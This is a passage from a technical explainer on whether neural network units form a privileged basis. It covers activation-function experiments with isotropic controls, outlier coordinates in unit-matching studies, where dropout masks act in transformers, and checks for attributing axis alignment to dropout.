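The causal evidence is cleaner for activation functions, because an experimenter can move their axes without changing anything else. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* did this in small autoencoders trained by gradient descent with momentum, without dropout or normalization. The measured layer had no activation function before it, so the function could influence it only through training. In one network, a tanh acting along rotated axes set 48 special directions in a layer of 24 units. The method swept a cone around and counted the activation vectors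 within about 26 degrees of its center.

Before training, the counts were low everywhere, but afterwards they peaked at the function's special directions. In some planes, a single peak contained around 90% of the data. In a network with 10 units, the same sweep along random directions or the standard axes showed no comparable pattern. For some functions, whose special directions formed a simplex (the corners of a generalized triangle), the activations consistently pointed away from those directions, so again, a privileged basis did not guarantee alignment.

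*Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* removed the axes instead of moving them. It compared ordinary tanh, which acts on each unit separately, with

$$f(h) = \tanh(\|h\|)\,\frac{h}{\|h\|},$$

which changes only the length of the vector. The two functions agree exactly for vectors on an axis. Five autoencoders of each kind, with 18 units in the measured layer, learned to reconstruct CIFAR photographs for up to 125 epochs.

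With ordinary tanh, the activations gathered into narrow beams along the axes or diagonally between them. The number of activation vectors close to a plane through two axes, summed over all such planes, typically grew from about 2,000 to about 200,000. With the isotropic function, this total stayed near 2,000 and the activations spread more smoothly. A similar comparison with leaky ReLU, which lets a fraction of each negative value through, showed the same difference.

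Several of the isotropic autoencoders with three hidden layers still formed clusters in their first hidden layer, mostly away from the standard axes. These clusters presumably reflect the images or the task. Clusters alone are therefore weak evidence of a privileged basis. They are stronger evidence if they appear along the same axes across training runs.

Some isotropic networks also showed faint bright spots on the standard axes. The paper attributes these to the measurement method, which counts the same vectors repeatedly because the planes all intersect along the axes. Similar spots appeared when the same networks were measured along rotated axes. An analyst who looked only at the standard axes might have mistaken the spots for alignment.

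### Do separate networks share their units?

If special axes come from the training recipe, networks trained separately with the same recipe should tend to develop similar units. The unit-matching studies suggest they do, although rotating the units lowered the match between language models only slightly.

This supports the idea that a privileged basis exists but is little evidence of what causes it. Two networks trained with the same recipe share their activation function, optimizer, normalization and dropout, all of which can act along the unit axes.

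Outlier coordinates can also distort the test. Suppose one coordinate in a stream of 1,000 has a standard deviation 20 times that of each of the others. After a random rotation, that coordinate supplies on average about 29% of the variance of every unit. If two networks both have such a coordinate and it tracks the same property of the input, their rotated units will correlate because of it, which could hide a real advantage of the original axes. The comparison is worth repeating without the outlier coordinates.

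### Where dropout sits in a transformer

"Trained with dropout" can refer to several different masks in a transformer. Some of them can't single out features at all.

| What the mask multiplies | What one mask value covers | Axes the mask could add |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings entering the stream | One coordinate of one token | Coordinates of the stream |
| A layer's output, before it joins the stream | One coordinate of one token's update | Coordinates of the stream |
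| Hidden units of a feed-forward layer | One unit for one token | None that the activation function lacks |
| Attention weights | One token's contribution to another, in one head | None |
| A whole attention head or layer | Everything that the head or layer writes | None inside the head or layer |

Masks on the stream are the ones to worry about. If layer $\ell$ computes the update $F_\ell(h)$, dropout on its output gives

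$$h_{\text{next}} = h + \frac{m}{q}\odot F_\ell(h),$$

with a separate mask value for each coordinate. Only signed permutations of the stream survive this noise. The mask acts on the new contribution and not on the running total, so a coordinate can be large in the stream and still receive little noise from a layer that adds little to it.

A feed-forward layer expands the vector into a larger set of hidden units, applies a function such as ReLU to each, and maps the result back. The function already makes the hidden units special, so applying dropout to them adds no new special axes.

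Attention dropout is easy to misread, because it also zeroes individual numbers. In one head, token $i$ receives

$$\sum_j \frac{m_{ij}}{q}\,A_{ij}\,v_j,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$ and $v_j$ is the vector that token $j$ supplies. Each mask value multiplies a whole vector $v_j$, so rotating all the vectors before or after the mask gives the same result. The noise singles out pairs of tokens and no feature direction. If a model has dropout only on its attention weights, dropout's own axes can't be the reason for meaningful coordinates in its stream.

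Even dropout masks on the residual stream rarely create new special axes, because a transformer trained with Adam, or with a separate normalization scale for each coordinate, already has the same ones. Dropout would be the only source of these axes if the optimizer and normalization treated all rotations of the stream alike.

### Checks before crediting dropout

The easiest check is to read the training configuration. It should give the drop rate, the position of each mask and whether values share a mask, along with the optimizer, activation function and kind of normalization. The code is more reliable than the paper, because a library's default settings may include dropout that the paper doesn't mention. If no mask acted along the axes in question, dropout could have affected them only indirectly, as in AlexNet, where the masks acted on later layers.

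The next step is to compare the layer with several randomly rotated copies. A clear difference shows that the original axes are special, but any of the causes above could produce it. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, particularly in a wide linear layer.

Attributing the difference to dropout requires retraining the network and changing only the noise. The comparison should include a run without noise, the matched isotropic control and, ideally, a run with the mask applied along rotated axes. A pattern caused by the mask should move with the mask's axes, much as activations followed the rotated tanh. If the pattern stays on the original coordinates, the optimizer, the activation function or the normalization is the more likely cause.

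All the runs need the same activation function and optimizer, but with Adam their effective learning rates may still differ. Suppose the gradient of a weight leaving a masked unit is steady except that dropout sometimes sets it to zero. Dividing the kept activations by the keep probability $q$ preserves the gradient's average but raises its mean square by a factor of $1/q$, so Adam's steps shrink by a factor of $\sqrt q$. At a drop rate of 50%, they are about 29% shorter. Isotropic noise can change the step sizes by a different amount, so a difference between the two runs may not be due only to the axes of their noise.

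It would therefore help to repeat the comparison with an optimizer that doesn't favor the stored coordinates, such as gradient descent with momentum, and with single-scale normalization. If dropout has an effect only with Adam, the two probably interact.

Each condition also needs several random seeds, and the networks should be compared at equal loss as well as after equal training time. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the runs without dropout had larger outliers and better perplexity. Comparing the networks at equal perplexity would show how much of the increase in outliers came from learning the task better.
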